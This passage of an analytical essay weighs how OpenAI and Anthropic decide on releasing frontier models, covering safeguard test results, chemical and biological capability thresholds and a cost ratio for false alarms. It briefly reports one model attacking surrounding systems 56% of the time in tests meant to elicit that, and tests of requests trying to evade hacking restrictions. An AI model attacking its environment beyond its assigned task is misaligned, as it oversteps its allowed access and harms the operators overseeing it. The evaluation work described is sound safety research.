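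OpenAI supported the release with evidence about the safeguards. In a set of requests that tried to get around restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In tests designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding systems instead of work on the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked 56% of the time and Astra never did. Neither result gives the probability of severe harm, which also depends on the other safeguards and on how many people try to misuse the model. OpenAI limited the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers at first. It also expected its safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, so it knowingly accepted extra false alarms on individual requests and actions.

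OpenAI made a similar choice in November 2026, when a Critical rating led it to restrict access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, instead of withholding it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released the model only to selected customers.

### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too, and released it with the same protections against chemical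 and biological misuse. A CB-1 alarm therefore means adding protections, as the alarm did for ChatGPT agent, and the same kind of calculation applies.

Anthropic has passed its models on CB-2, but with increasing doubt. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, while calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If Anthropic put the probability that Mythos 5 had CB-2 capabilities at 10%, the pass was optimal only if K was below 9. At 1%, K could be as high as 99.

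Anthropic already treated the model as CB-1, so K compares only the additional harm that stronger precautions would prevent with their added burden. If the existing protections would stop nearly all misuse, K could be as low as these limits even though an attack could kill a great many people. A critic who thinks the protections would stop only half of the misuse should arrive at a much higher K.

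When in doubt, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as dangerous, while Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as safe under CB-2. The companies were uncertain about different abilities and their alarms had different costs, so these choices don't show that Anthropic is less cautious.

Anthropic has also changed the capability threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to focus on whether a model could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. The difference could matter for Mythos 5. Anthropic also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which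 might have been enough to meet the threshold under its earlier wording.

Changing the definition of danger changes the prior, the likelihoods and K. Suppose that 20% of models met an old definition and only 5% meet a new one. The 15% that no longer count as dangerous can do as much harm as before. If releasing one of them does as much damage as 30 false alarms, a calculation that treats them as harmless leaves out an expected cost of 4.5 false alarms per model. A developer can correct this by including that harm in the cost of a "correct" pass.

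The evidence for these judgments may also be getting harder to convert into likelihood ratios. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on the later model Mythos 5.1 notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. According to *Section 2* of the unofficial notes, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has emphasized yes-or-no capability thresholds less and overall assessments of risk more. An overall assessment can include more evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to infer the threshold behind it.

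### Risk in words

OpenAI's biological assessment of ChatGPT agent and its August and September announcements about Astra contain no prior, K or likelihood ratio. Anthropic expresses some conclusions on an informal scale. In September 2026, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. If "very low" means 0.1% and "low" means 1%, this change should reverse the release decision for anyone with a K between 99 and 999. If the words mean 0.001% and 0.01%, it should reverse the decision only for a K between about 10,000 and 100,000.

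Even a numerical cap on risk, such as aviation's, doesn't reveal K unless we also know what the flights are worth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. These requirements make the decision threshold stricter but don't give it a numerical value.

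A developer could publish just its action probability, for example by promising to add safeguards whenever the probability that a model has reached a capability threshold exceeds 5%. If it also published its probability for each model, outsiders could check whether it applied the same standard to every release. It could give a range if a single number would suggest more precision than its estimates have. A developer that uses a word like "sufficiently" instead still relies on the same uncertain estimates, but outsiders can't examine them.
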